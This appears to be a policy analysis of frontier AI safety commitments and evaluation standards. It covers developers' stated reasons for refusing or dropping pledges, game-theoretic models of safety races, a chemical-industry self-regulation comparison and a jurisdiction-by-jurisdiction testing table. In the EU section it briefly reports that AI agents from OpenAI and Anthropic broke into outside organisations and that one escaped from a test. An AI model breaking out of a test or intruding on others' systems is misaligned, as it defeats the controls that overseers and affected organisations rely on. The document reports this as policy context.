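The absence of Google, Meta and xAI from the Paris Call's signatories does not prove that any of them rejects outside checks. Under the American accord, an auditor examines each company's own controls, which can differ between companies, while the Paris Call aims for a common framework. A company might support the first approach but not the second. It might also have followed its own government, which did not join the Paris Call either, objected to one sentence, or not finished its legal review in time. All of these explanations fit the known facts, and the companies have confirmed none of them. Even "refusal" may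 be too strong, since the organisers left the declaration open to new signatories.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed both texts, so the two are at least compatible. Drafters who want the missing companies to join a common standard would do better to ask them which sentence they cannot accept than to base it on a guess.

### When a developer argues that the promise did not apply

A developer can also remain signed up to a commitment but argue that it did not cover a particular model. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as an "experimental" model. It published the model card, a short document about the model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. Critics argued that this fell short of the commitment Google and other companies made in Seoul to assess risks before deploying a model and to be open about how they did so.

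The dispute was partly about what counts as a release. The documentation was late if an experimental version that the public can use counts, but on time if the release is the later version without the experimental label. The Seoul text does not settle which reading is right. In September 2025, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported that civil-society groups were worried Google DeepMind was failing in its commitments through "a novel way to release new models". It also reported that Google DeepMind, like OpenAI and Anthropic, was still sharing models with government testers in the United States and the United Kingdom. The company was evidently willing to have its models tested, so the remaining dispute is over the timing and the publication of results.

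A common standard could remove this reason far more easily than it could remove Meta's complaint about scope. It would need to define the event that starts the duty, such as the public first getting access, whatever the developer calls the version. It would also need separate deadlines for finishing the tests and publishing the results, because a company can finish its tests before a launch but publish the results weeks later.

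A similar argument came up over a later Google model, this time about what counts as a new model. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. According to Gallagher, it scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, the company added that it had done additional safety evaluations.

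Google gave its reason at the time, but the two answers are hard to reconcile. If the earlier evaluations covered the update, it is unclear why Google needed more, and if they did not, the first answer was incomplete. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and the timing led Gallagher to suspect that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. A standard could require new tests when a score on a named benchmark rises by a stated amount, without anyone needing to know which model was underneath.

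In the same month, OpenAI gave a reason that directly concerned measurement. It rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Gallagher argues that the rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous", and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously over long periods. It added that it had no robust way to evaluate that ability.

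Other commentators thought the wording was clear. But if OpenAI's reading is right, a common test for long-range autonomy would have removed part of the reason OpenAI gave. As with competitor clauses, drafters should also say what happens when evidence is missing. For example, the safeguard could apply until a test shows that the model lacks the ability.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment

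On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if the capabilities of its models outran its safeguards. It published the new policy the same day, with a long explanation of its reasons. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a reply in which Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, dated early discussion of something like the new policy to January 2025. The version that Anthropic published in May 2025 still contained the old promise.

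Anthropic first describes the old policy's successes, saying that it pushed the company to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. It then attributes the change to a "zone of ambiguity" in evaluations, "an anti-regulatory political climate", and requirements at the higher levels that are "very hard to meet unilaterally".

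#### Ambiguous evaluations

Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, it could show governments and other companies that a danger had arrived. But as its models approached thresholds, the company could not tell whether they had passed them. It wrote that "the science of model evaluation isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers". It gave the example of biology, where its models now passed most of the quick tests. Those tests could therefore no longer rule out the risk, and they had never been able to confirm it. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available before such trials finish.

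A common standard would address some of this. Developers and governments can settle by agreement how much help to a novice is too much. Only research can show how well test scores predict success in a real attack, but a standard can at least specify what developers must assume while slow studies are under way.

Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases anyway, but it complains that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action by everyone else. A threshold that other companies and governments had agreed on beforehand might have fixed this, because they would have found it harder to dismiss a result that crossed it. Improving Anthropic's tests privately would not have fixed it.

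#### The political climate

No evaluation standard would change the political climate. Anthropic complains that governments have moved slowly and now prioritize competitiveness and growth, and that safety has made little progress at the US federal level. In the same post, Anthropic credits California, New York and the EU with starting to require safety frameworks, so its complaint is mostly about the US federal government.

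Gallagher raises a difficulty for this part of the account. When California's law was about to take effect, Anthropic could have submitted its existing policy, including the promise to pause, as the framework the law requires. Instead, it published a separate, thinner document with risk tiers but no binding measures attached to them. The law could have made the promise enforceable, and Anthropic chose to keep it voluntary. Anthropic might fairly answer that the law would have bound it to a demanding promise its rivals had never made, but that answer relies on competition as well as politics.

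#### Safeguards that no company can achieve alone

Anthropic's main example here is security. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights from theft. RAND's highest security level is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND judged this level "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic adds that it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

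An evaluation standard could set out how to test such protection, but it could not provide the protection or the government help that RAND thinks a company would need. This cause would therefore remain even if every developer measured security the same way.

#### Whether competition was the real cause

The three causes do not fully explain the decision to drop the promise. Anthropic's old policy already called for a pause if the company could not put safeguards in place. Ambiguous tests did not rule out a pause either, since Anthropic was already treating uncertain cases as if the threshold had been passed. The explanation also needs the assumption that pausing alone would do no good, or would mean sacrificing too much, because other companies would carry on.

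Anthropic's leaders made that argument openly. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

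Critics saw competition as the decisive cause. Gallagher thinks the old policy's requirements were sound and that it failed because it applied only to Anthropic. She points to a July 2024 forecast by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They thought investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety promises that reduced their returns. thezvi thought that press reports blaming competitive pressure left a lot out but did not seem wrong, and added that a company that breaks a promise should answer for it even if breaking it was the right decision. Some critics accept that Anthropic was right to break its promise. Oliver Habryka, whom thezvi quotes at length, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said Anthropic should never have published it.

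The old policy's competitor clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic did not use this clause, and its February explanation includes no claim that any rival had met this condition. Instead, it rewrote the policy, which allowed it to drop the promise without having to show that the condition was met.

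In reply, Kaplan denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn". He argued that if Anthropic stopped, it would probably lose its relevance at the frontier at a time when it was adding no risk of its own. He also said it would do as well as its competitors or better if all of them were transparently doing the right thing. Sam Bowman, another employee, conceded that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like". Thomas blamed the failure on changing political will, limited uptake by other companies and the difficulty of specifying exact thresholds years in advance. He also thought he and colleagues had made the early promises sound firmer than they should have.

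Anthropic and its critics agree that it would not stop alone while its rivals continued, but they disagree about whether that is a good reason for the change. The evidence does not support the stronger charge that the company invented the measurement problem as an excuse. Chris Painter of METR, which had no reason to defend Anthropic, also saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing risk were falling behind the models. He worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

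Competition and poor measurement also made each other worse. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new policy from inside Anthropic, wrote that the old one had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If the company found that a model had crossed a threshold, it could have faced a ruinous delay, and the tests were vague enough to leave the finding to judgement. Karnofsky does not believe that the company made unreasonable calls as a result. But if he is right about the pressure, it would have much less influence on the findings under a standard with fixed cut-offs and an independent judge. A pause would still cost a company just as much, and the company might withdraw from the standard to avoid that cost.

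Anthropic has continued to accept tests. In its February policy, it promised to report on risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and later in the year it signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call. But it dropped the consequence it had promised if a test result was bad, which suggests that more or better testing would not by itself have led it to keep that promise.

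thezvi offered a way to check the critics' view against later events. If Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, he wrote, he would have been wrong about how little the new policy would restrain it. The pause in releases that the company began on 30 November 2026 could become such a case. After less than a week, nobody can tell how long it will last or how much it will cost.

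### Inconsistent rules as a reason

None of the developers in these cases explained their best-known refusals and withdrawals by citing confusion over different rules in different jurisdictions, though this is a common argument for harmonising AI evaluations. Kaplan's "legal uncertainties" arose from the EU's Code, and he complained about its scope relative to the EU's own Act. xAI objected to rules on copyright and innovation. Anthropic criticised governments for doing too little, and did not claim that their demands conflicted. Other developers may have complained about conflicting rules.

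The closest example came from Meta when it signed the labelling code in July 2026. PPC Land quotes Meta's warning that a growing array of labels and disclosures could confuse people while "adding additional regulatory complexity for providers". Google also warned about complexity when it signed. Both companies were talking about content labels, and neither treated the problem as a reason not to sign.

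Companies could still have cited inconsistent rules, since one that offers the same model in Europe, Britain and the United States does deal with different testers and expectations. But a drafter who assumes that a company gave this reason when it did not will expect the wrong results. For example, the drafter would expect Meta to sign the EU Code once Brussels and Washington agree on a test. Nothing in Meta's stated reasons supports this, because a measure that Meta considers outside the scope of the AI Act would still be outside it if the United States adopted the same measure.

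## Working out whether a shared test would change a developer's choice

A shared test could show developers what their rivals are doing, but this would affect their choices only if they would act differently once they knew. We can use a simple model of two developers to help work out when they would.

### A promise that depends on a rival

Each developer decides whether to keep or skip costly safeguards without knowing what the other has decided. The table shows one developer's payoffs, and the other developer's are the same. The numbers are illustrative and represent everything the developer cares about, including sales, reputation and the risk of a disaster.

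| | Rival keeps its safeguards | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer keeps its safeguards** | 4 | 0 |
| **Developer skips them** | 3 | 2 |

Both developers do best if both keep their safeguards. A developer that keeps its safeguards while its rival drops them does worst, because it bears the cost, loses customers to the rival and still faces the risk of an accident that the rival causes.

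Let p be the probability, in the developer's view, that its rival keeps its safeguards. Keeping its own safeguards is then worth 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p on average, and skipping them is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2. The developer keeps its safeguards only if 4p is greater than p + 2, which means p must be above 2/3.

Suppose each developer thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the other will keep its safeguards. Keeping its own then has an expected value of 2.4, and skipping them 2.6. Both therefore skip and get 2 each, although each would have kept its safeguards if it had been sure the other would too. Anthropic's and OpenAI's competitor clauses are real examples of promises that depend on what rivals do.

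Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then working at OpenAI, set out the general form of this calculation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They list five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust that the other side will cooperate, a larger gain from cooperating together, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting the other side, and a worse result when nobody cooperates. A test directly affects only trust. The other four are payoffs, and changing them can make a test unnecessary. For example, suppose developers shared the cost of research on safeguards, and this raised the payoff for being the only one to keep them from 0 to 1. A developer would then keep its safeguards whenever p was above 1/2, so a belief of 0.6 would be enough.

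### Adding a test

Now the rival takes a test and publishes the result before the developer decides. A safe rival, meaning one that keeps its safeguards, passes 90% of the time. If rivals choose their own tests, an unsafe one can look for an easy test, so we assume it passes 80% of the time. With a starting belief of 0.6, 60 out of 100 rivals are safe and 40 are not. Then 54 safe rivals and 32 unsafe ones pass, so a rival that passes is safe with probability 54/86, or about 0.63. This is still below 2/3, so the developer doesn't keep its promise even though the rival passed.

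Suppose instead that everyone takes a common test, which unsafe rivals pass only 20% of the time. Only 8 unsafe rivals pass, and the probability that a passing rival is safe rises to 54/62, or about 0.87. Keeping the promise is worth 3.48 and skipping it is worth 2.87, so the developer keeps it. The rival makes the same calculation about the developer, so each needs to see the other's result.

A much weaker common test would still persuade a developer with a starting belief of 0.6, as long as unsafe developers pass it less than 67.5% of the time. A developer that distrusts its rival more needs a better test. If its starting belief is below about 0.31, it will not be persuaded by its rival passing a test that unsafe developers pass 20% of the time.

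Having more rivals also makes it harder for a shared test to give a developer enough assurance. Suppose a developer needs all three of its rivals to be safe and initially puts the probability that each is safe at 0.6. If all three pass the common test, that probability rises to 0.87 for each, so the probability that all are safe is 0.87 cubed, or about 0.66, which is just below what the developer needs. The real frontier has more than four developers, so its test would have to let fewer unsafe ones through.

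A test can also lead a developer to break a promise it would otherwise have kept. A developer that initially sees a 0.8 probability that its rival is safe keeps its own safeguards if there is no test. If the rival then fails the common test, that probability drops to 1/3 and the developer skips its safeguards, even though one in three of the rivals that fail is safe.

### When no test helps

Suppose skipping alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first company to release a new model wins most of the market. Skipping is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 3p + 2. Keeping would be better only if p were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a developer that is certain of its rival's safety gets 5 by skipping and only 4 by keeping.

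Both developers end up with 2, as they did when each had a belief of 0.6. With the original payoffs, the cause was a lack of information, which a good enough test could fix. Now the cause is their incentives, in what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, and even a perfect test would not change the result.

If skipping alone has an intermediate payoff, such as 3.5, the developer needs a belief above 0.8, which a pass on the common test still provides. If the payoff is above about 3.7, the common test is too weak, and at 4 or more no test is strong enough.

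A test can still help with an incentive problem if failing it carries a penalty. Suppose the payoff for being the only developer to skip safeguards is 5. A developer that is sure its rival will keep its safeguards will then keep its own if the penalty for failing the common test is more than about 1.4. With self-chosen tests, the penalty would have to be more than 10, because unsafe developers rarely fail them.

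### Telling the two problems apart

To find out which problem a developer has, a drafter needs to know whether the developer would keep a safeguard if it were sure its rivals were keeping theirs.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out when a country does better by speeding up than by being careful in a two-country race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Arriving first is worth A and arriving second is worth B. If one country is careful and the other speeds up, the careful one arrives first with probability x, which is below one half. Speeding up also creates a risk, counted as a loss of c for each country. A country that speeds up against a careful rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c.

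If the gain is larger than the shared risk, c, the countries have an incentive problem. If it is smaller, they have an information problem. They can cooperate as long as each trusts the other to be careful, so ways of verifying this become useful. For example, if A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3, the gain is 1.2. There is then an incentive problem if c is 1 and an information problem if c is 2. Companies may be more prone to incentive problems than countries, because much of the damage from a disaster would fall on people who are neither their owners nor their customers.

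These payoffs don't appear in a company's accounts, and published models differ partly because they assume different ones. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, but it defines each side's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Because that formula includes no cost of disaster, slowing down for safety always looks like a loss. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a certain market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can cause premature releases, but that companies may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. A drafter should therefore not assume that every developer gains by moving first.

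Companies' statements are weak evidence of which problem they face. Jared Kaplan's claim that Anthropic would do well if all its competitors behaved responsibly describes an information problem, but a company with an incentive problem would have good reason to say the same. Support for binding rules doesn't settle the question either, because a developer that would skip its safeguards if left free to choose might sincerely want a law that binds everyone. It would prefer the payoff when all developers keep their safeguards (4) to the payoff when none do (2).

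Behaviour is better evidence, especially what a developer does after a rival has visibly adopted a safeguard. A developer that then adopts it without outside pressure probably lacked only information. The answer may differ between safeguards at the same company, since it gains little by skipping a cheap misuse filter but could win the market by skipping a six-month pause. It may also depend on who is ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices, but that those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. A company might therefore keep its promise while it is level with its rivals and abandon it when it falls behind.

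### Information that makes a race riskier

The test described so far shows only whether a rival keeps its safeguards. Tests of dangerous capabilities also show how advanced the rival is, which can increase the danger.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill, from zero to a maximum, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's precautions, so a winner with precautions of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

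For two teams that see a rival's success as no better than a disaster, with the maximum skill set at 2, the model's formulas give zero risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's skill, even its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own skill, and 42% if each knows both teams' skills. When both skills are public, the leading team can see how close its rival is, and in a close race it cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

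Making every team's skill public can be safer than letting each team know only its own when the teams are less hostile and skill matters less, although it is safest if no team knows even its own skill. A later study, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also found that revealing rivals' capabilities increases the danger in one way and reduces it in another.

The harmful information in Armstrong and colleagues' model is about skill, so the model gives no reason to keep safeguards secret. A standard could require developers to publish whether their safeguards passed and to share capability scores only in confidence. This would not fully separate the two, because under an if-then commitment, a developer that announces stronger safeguards may also reveal that its model has crossed a capability threshold.

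*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a similar leak. In its model, a laboratory can publish verified evidence that its AI is dangerous. Defenders use the warning to protect themselves, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they withhold warnings more often. Paying laboratories to report can produce more warnings but also make rivals more likely to speed up after each one. Adding a confidential channel can make rivals less likely to react to each public warning. Even so, if a laboratory's only reward for reporting is a lower risk of accidents, its voluntary warnings reduce that risk overall.

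### Developers that can respond to each other

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their precautions only once. Developers that interact repeatedly can also use information about a rival to detect cheating and punish it.

Suppose that the developers choose again every year, that a developer gets 5 a year for skipping its safeguards alone, compared with 4 when both keep them, and that each will skip for good once it catches the other skipping. A developer that cheats gets 5 a year until its rival finds out and 2 a year afterwards. If discovery takes one year, a developer will keep its safeguards as long as it values next year's payoff at least 33% as much as this year's. If discovery takes two years, that threshold rises to 58%, and if it takes four years, to 76%. Regular tests that expose cheating quickly can therefore give developers a reason to keep their safeguards when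 a single test cannot.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a more realistic version, in which two companies continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both companies' profits. If the danger is low, restraint cannot last. If it is moderate, both racing and restraint are stable, so the result depends on what each company expects the other to do. If it is high, a company gains by slowing down even when its rival always races, so permanent racing is no longer stable.

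Fudenberg and Koh then assume that companies can hide new models for a while before releasing them. If safety research moves at half the maximum development speed, a company that races in secret for a year gains a lead worth half a year of full-speed work. When the danger is moderate, restraint lasts only if rivals find out soon enough. When the danger is low, no amount of openness can sustain restraint, and when it is high, restraint is possible however long the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, such as those from METR, could shorten the delay. A standard that tests models only at release would not shorten it.

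Information about a rival's capabilities makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model because companies can respond to what they learn, whereas it encourages recklessness in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where they can't. Capability results are therefore most useful to developers that already have an agreement to enforce, and riskier for those that have none.

### A shared code without sanctions

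The US chemical industry has tried a shared code with no common test or penalties. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, its main trade body, created the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. Several accidents had damaged the whole industry's reputation, above all the one at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

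Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required procedures but set no targets for results. For example, companies had to keep reducing their waste and emissions, but no code specified by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check it. When researchers studied the programme in the late 1990s, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

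In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with other companies using the emissions reports that US law requires. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business.

At the start of the programme, members polluted more than comparable companies. King and Lenox argue that poor performers had the most to gain from joining, because they could learn from better companies and the shared label could act as a "smoke screen" that made the two harder to tell apart. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts individual companies to leave the effort to others.

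The evidence that the code itself attracted polluters is weaker. Companies took part by belonging to the trade association, so most of the first participants were already members when the code began. Companies that joined later also polluted more than non-members, but so did companies that left.

After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to similar companies. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the evidence that membership made companies worse is weak. King and Lenox are more confident that membership did not make companies better. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but by one estimate, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 among members. The study measured only emissions,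 so members may have made more progress in other areas, such as worker safety.

King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that earlier research had judged highly successful. The institute could rely on a government regulator to act against a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown after the institute shared its assessment. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so sanctions may not explain the whole difference. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes use outside pressure to discipline members and evaluate compliance impartially, often through third parties. Responsible Care eventually introduced what the trade magazine Chemical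 Processing called "mandatory compliance and auditing features".

AI developers resemble the early members of Responsible Care in some ways. A disaster at one company could damage the reputation of all of them, and their frameworks mostly let them choose their own tests and judge the results. If unsafe developers can sign a commitment as easily as safe ones, a signature is not evidence that the signatory is safe, and if unsafe developers are more likely to sign, it is evidence against it.

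The comparison with Responsible Care is limited because the program had neither a common test nor sanctions, so its record cannot show whether a common test alone would have been enough. There are also far fewer frontier developers than chemical companies, and most are well known, so it is harder for a poor performer to go unnoticed.

Outsiders have less data for judging AI developers than King and Lenox had for the companies they studied. Those companies' emissions reports were public throughout the study, though King and Lenox had to adjust them for toxicity, size and type of business to compare companies fairly. AI developers do not publish even unadjusted data that would allow such a comparison of their safeguards, so if signatories of an AI commitment did no better than other companies, outsiders might never find out.

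## Comparing what each jurisdiction asks developers to test

A developer that signs no voluntary commitment may still have legal duties wherever it offers a model. A drafter can compare the texts that set these duties on six points: whom each text covers, which risks it covers, what evaluation it requires, who performs the evaluation, what the developer files or publishes, and what the penalty is.

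People often use "testing requirements" to refer to three different obligations. A law can make a developer run a test, describe the tests it has chosen, or let someone else run one.

The table is current as of early December 2026. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and "operations" are the individual calculations a computer performs to train a model.

| Jurisdiction and status | Covers | Risks | Evaluation | Who tests | Filed or published | Penalty |
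|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU:** AI Act, with a voluntary Code; enforceable since August 2026 | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Systemic risks; the Code names CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation | State-of-the-art tests, including adversarial ones; the Code adds demands on quality | Developer and, with exceptions, independent evaluators; the AI Office can also test | Framework, model reports and serious incidents to the AI Office; some summaries public | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
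| **California:** SB 53; in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | Developer, which must describe how it uses third parties | Public framework and release report; risk summaries and incidents to the state | Up to $1 million per violation |
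| **New York:** RAISE Act; in force from 1 January 2027 | As California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | As California | As California | As California | As California, plus a disclosure statement | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| **US federal:** voluntary framework under a June 2026 order | Developers that take part | Details not public | Details not public | Government | Model access up to 30 days before release | None for declining |
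| **UK:** voluntary agreements | Developers that agree | Misuse and loss of control, among others | Agreed case by case | UK AISI | Model access; the institute publishes some results | None |
| **China:** rules for generative AI services, in force since 2023 | Services for the public that could influence opinion | Mainly illegal or politically sensitive content, discrimination and infringement of rights | Question tests with numerical pass marks | Provider or an assessor it hires | Safety assessment to the regulator before launch | Orders to correct or suspend the service, and fines under other laws |
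| **Korea:** AI Basic Act; in force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines | Systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that meet further criteria | Safety risks over the system's lifetime | Risk assessment and mitigation, with no fixed test | Developer | Results to the science ministry | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| **Japan:** AI Promotion Act of 2025 | Businesses that develop or use AI | Set out in guidance | None required | Developer, if it chooses | Cooperation with government inquiries | None |
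| **Singapore:** voluntary frameworks and testing tools | Developers that take part | Set out in guidance | None required | Developer or a private tester | Nothing by law | None |

China is the only one of these jurisdictions with a numerical pass mark. Its technical standard requires providers to test a model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. This is very close in form to a common evaluation standard, but it mostly tests what a chatbot will say, so a model could pass and still be able to help build a weapon.

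### The European Union

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it does not contain those protocols. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice provides some of the missing detail for developers that sign it, while those that refuse must show compliance by other means.

Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test. A hacking test lacks it if the model failed only because someone had misconfigured the target computer. External validity means that the result carries over to conditions outside the test. A score on questions about viruses lacks it if the score doesn't predict how much the model would help someone in a laboratory.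 Reproducibility means that another team with the same data, code and conditions would get consistent results.

Under the appendix, developers should also draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and bring in independent evaluators. They can skip the independent evaluators if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified.

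These requirements rule out careless tests but do not specify which test to use or set a limit on acceptable results, so they would not settle a disagreement like the one between the two novice studies.

The EU can at least ask developers for evidence. In October 2026, the AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had broken into outside organisations. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews reporting, quotes the Commission's Henna Virkkunen as saying the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

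Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agent had escaped from a test.

### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten matters, including capability thresholds, the use of third parties and the adoption of national and international standards. The law specifies no test and sets no minimum for any of them, but the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish basic information and report incidents, but the penalty clause does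 not cover it.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) uses its title as the name for this approach, in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives public bodies ways to check the companies' claims. It lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, also recommends starting with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

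Verification is the weaker part of California's law, which gives the state no power to test models itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to follow California's law closely, and the differences are mostly administrative. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts, and it must pay a share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

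A more important difference may be that New York gives its financial regulator broad power to make rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A separate bill, in committee in May 2026, would require the regulator to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. If it passed, New York could reject a framework for being too weak. It is not clear that California can do this.

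Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law modelled on the other two. It adds a yearly audit by an independent third party (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). An auditor can check whether a developer did what it promised, but vague promises are hard to audit, just as they are hard to enforce.

### Government testing in the United States and the United Kingdom

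The US federal government and the UK do not require developers to test anything. They ask for access and run the tests themselves.

The American order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, though, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A Lawfare analysis in October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the result a licensing system in practice.

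The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. So the public cannot tell which tests the government runs, what result would count against a model, or whether every developer gets the same treatment. A developer that has gone through the process can truthfully say that the government tested its model, but outsiders cannot judge how much that testing shows.

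The UK AISI also tests models by agreement. The government has published memoranda of understanding with several developers, but these describe broad areas of cooperation and do not commit a developer to a particular test. The institute publishes some of its results, which gives outsiders more information than they have in the American case. A bad result does not automatically oblige the developer to do anything in either country.

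### One model in four places

Take an invented developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue that has signed the EU Code. It trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, releases it in the EU and California on the same day, and offers it beforehand to government testers in the US and the UK. It must produce:

- a notice to the European Commission, within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass 10^25 operations;
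- a safety framework, with the full version going to the AI Office and a version that meets California's list on the developer's website;
- evaluations of the four risks that the Code names and any other systemic risks the developer has identified, done to the standard of Appendix 3, plus any further tests that its Californian framework promises;
- a model report for the AI Office;
- a public transparency report for California, which summarises the risk assessments, their results and the part that third-party evaluators played;
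- a summary for California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company;
- incident reports, which the Code wants within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger;
- access for the American and British testers, on whatever terms it has agreed with each.

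The developer can meet most of these requirements with one set of tests. If it has met Appendix 3, it can write the Californian report from the same results, and California's law lets it include that report in an ordinary model card. But tests that satisfy California could fall short of the Code. The EU could fine this developer up to $600 million, while California could seek $1 million per violation.

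From January 2027, a developer releasing the model in New York would also have to provide the disclosure statement and another set of summaries, and report incidents within 72 hours. These requirements would not oblige it to run any new tests.

If the developer had trained an equally capable model with only 5 × 10^25 operations, the EU's list would stay the same, but most of California's would no longer apply. The model would not be a "frontier model" under SB 53, so the developer would not have to publish a transparency report on it, and the state would encourage but not require the developer to report incidents.

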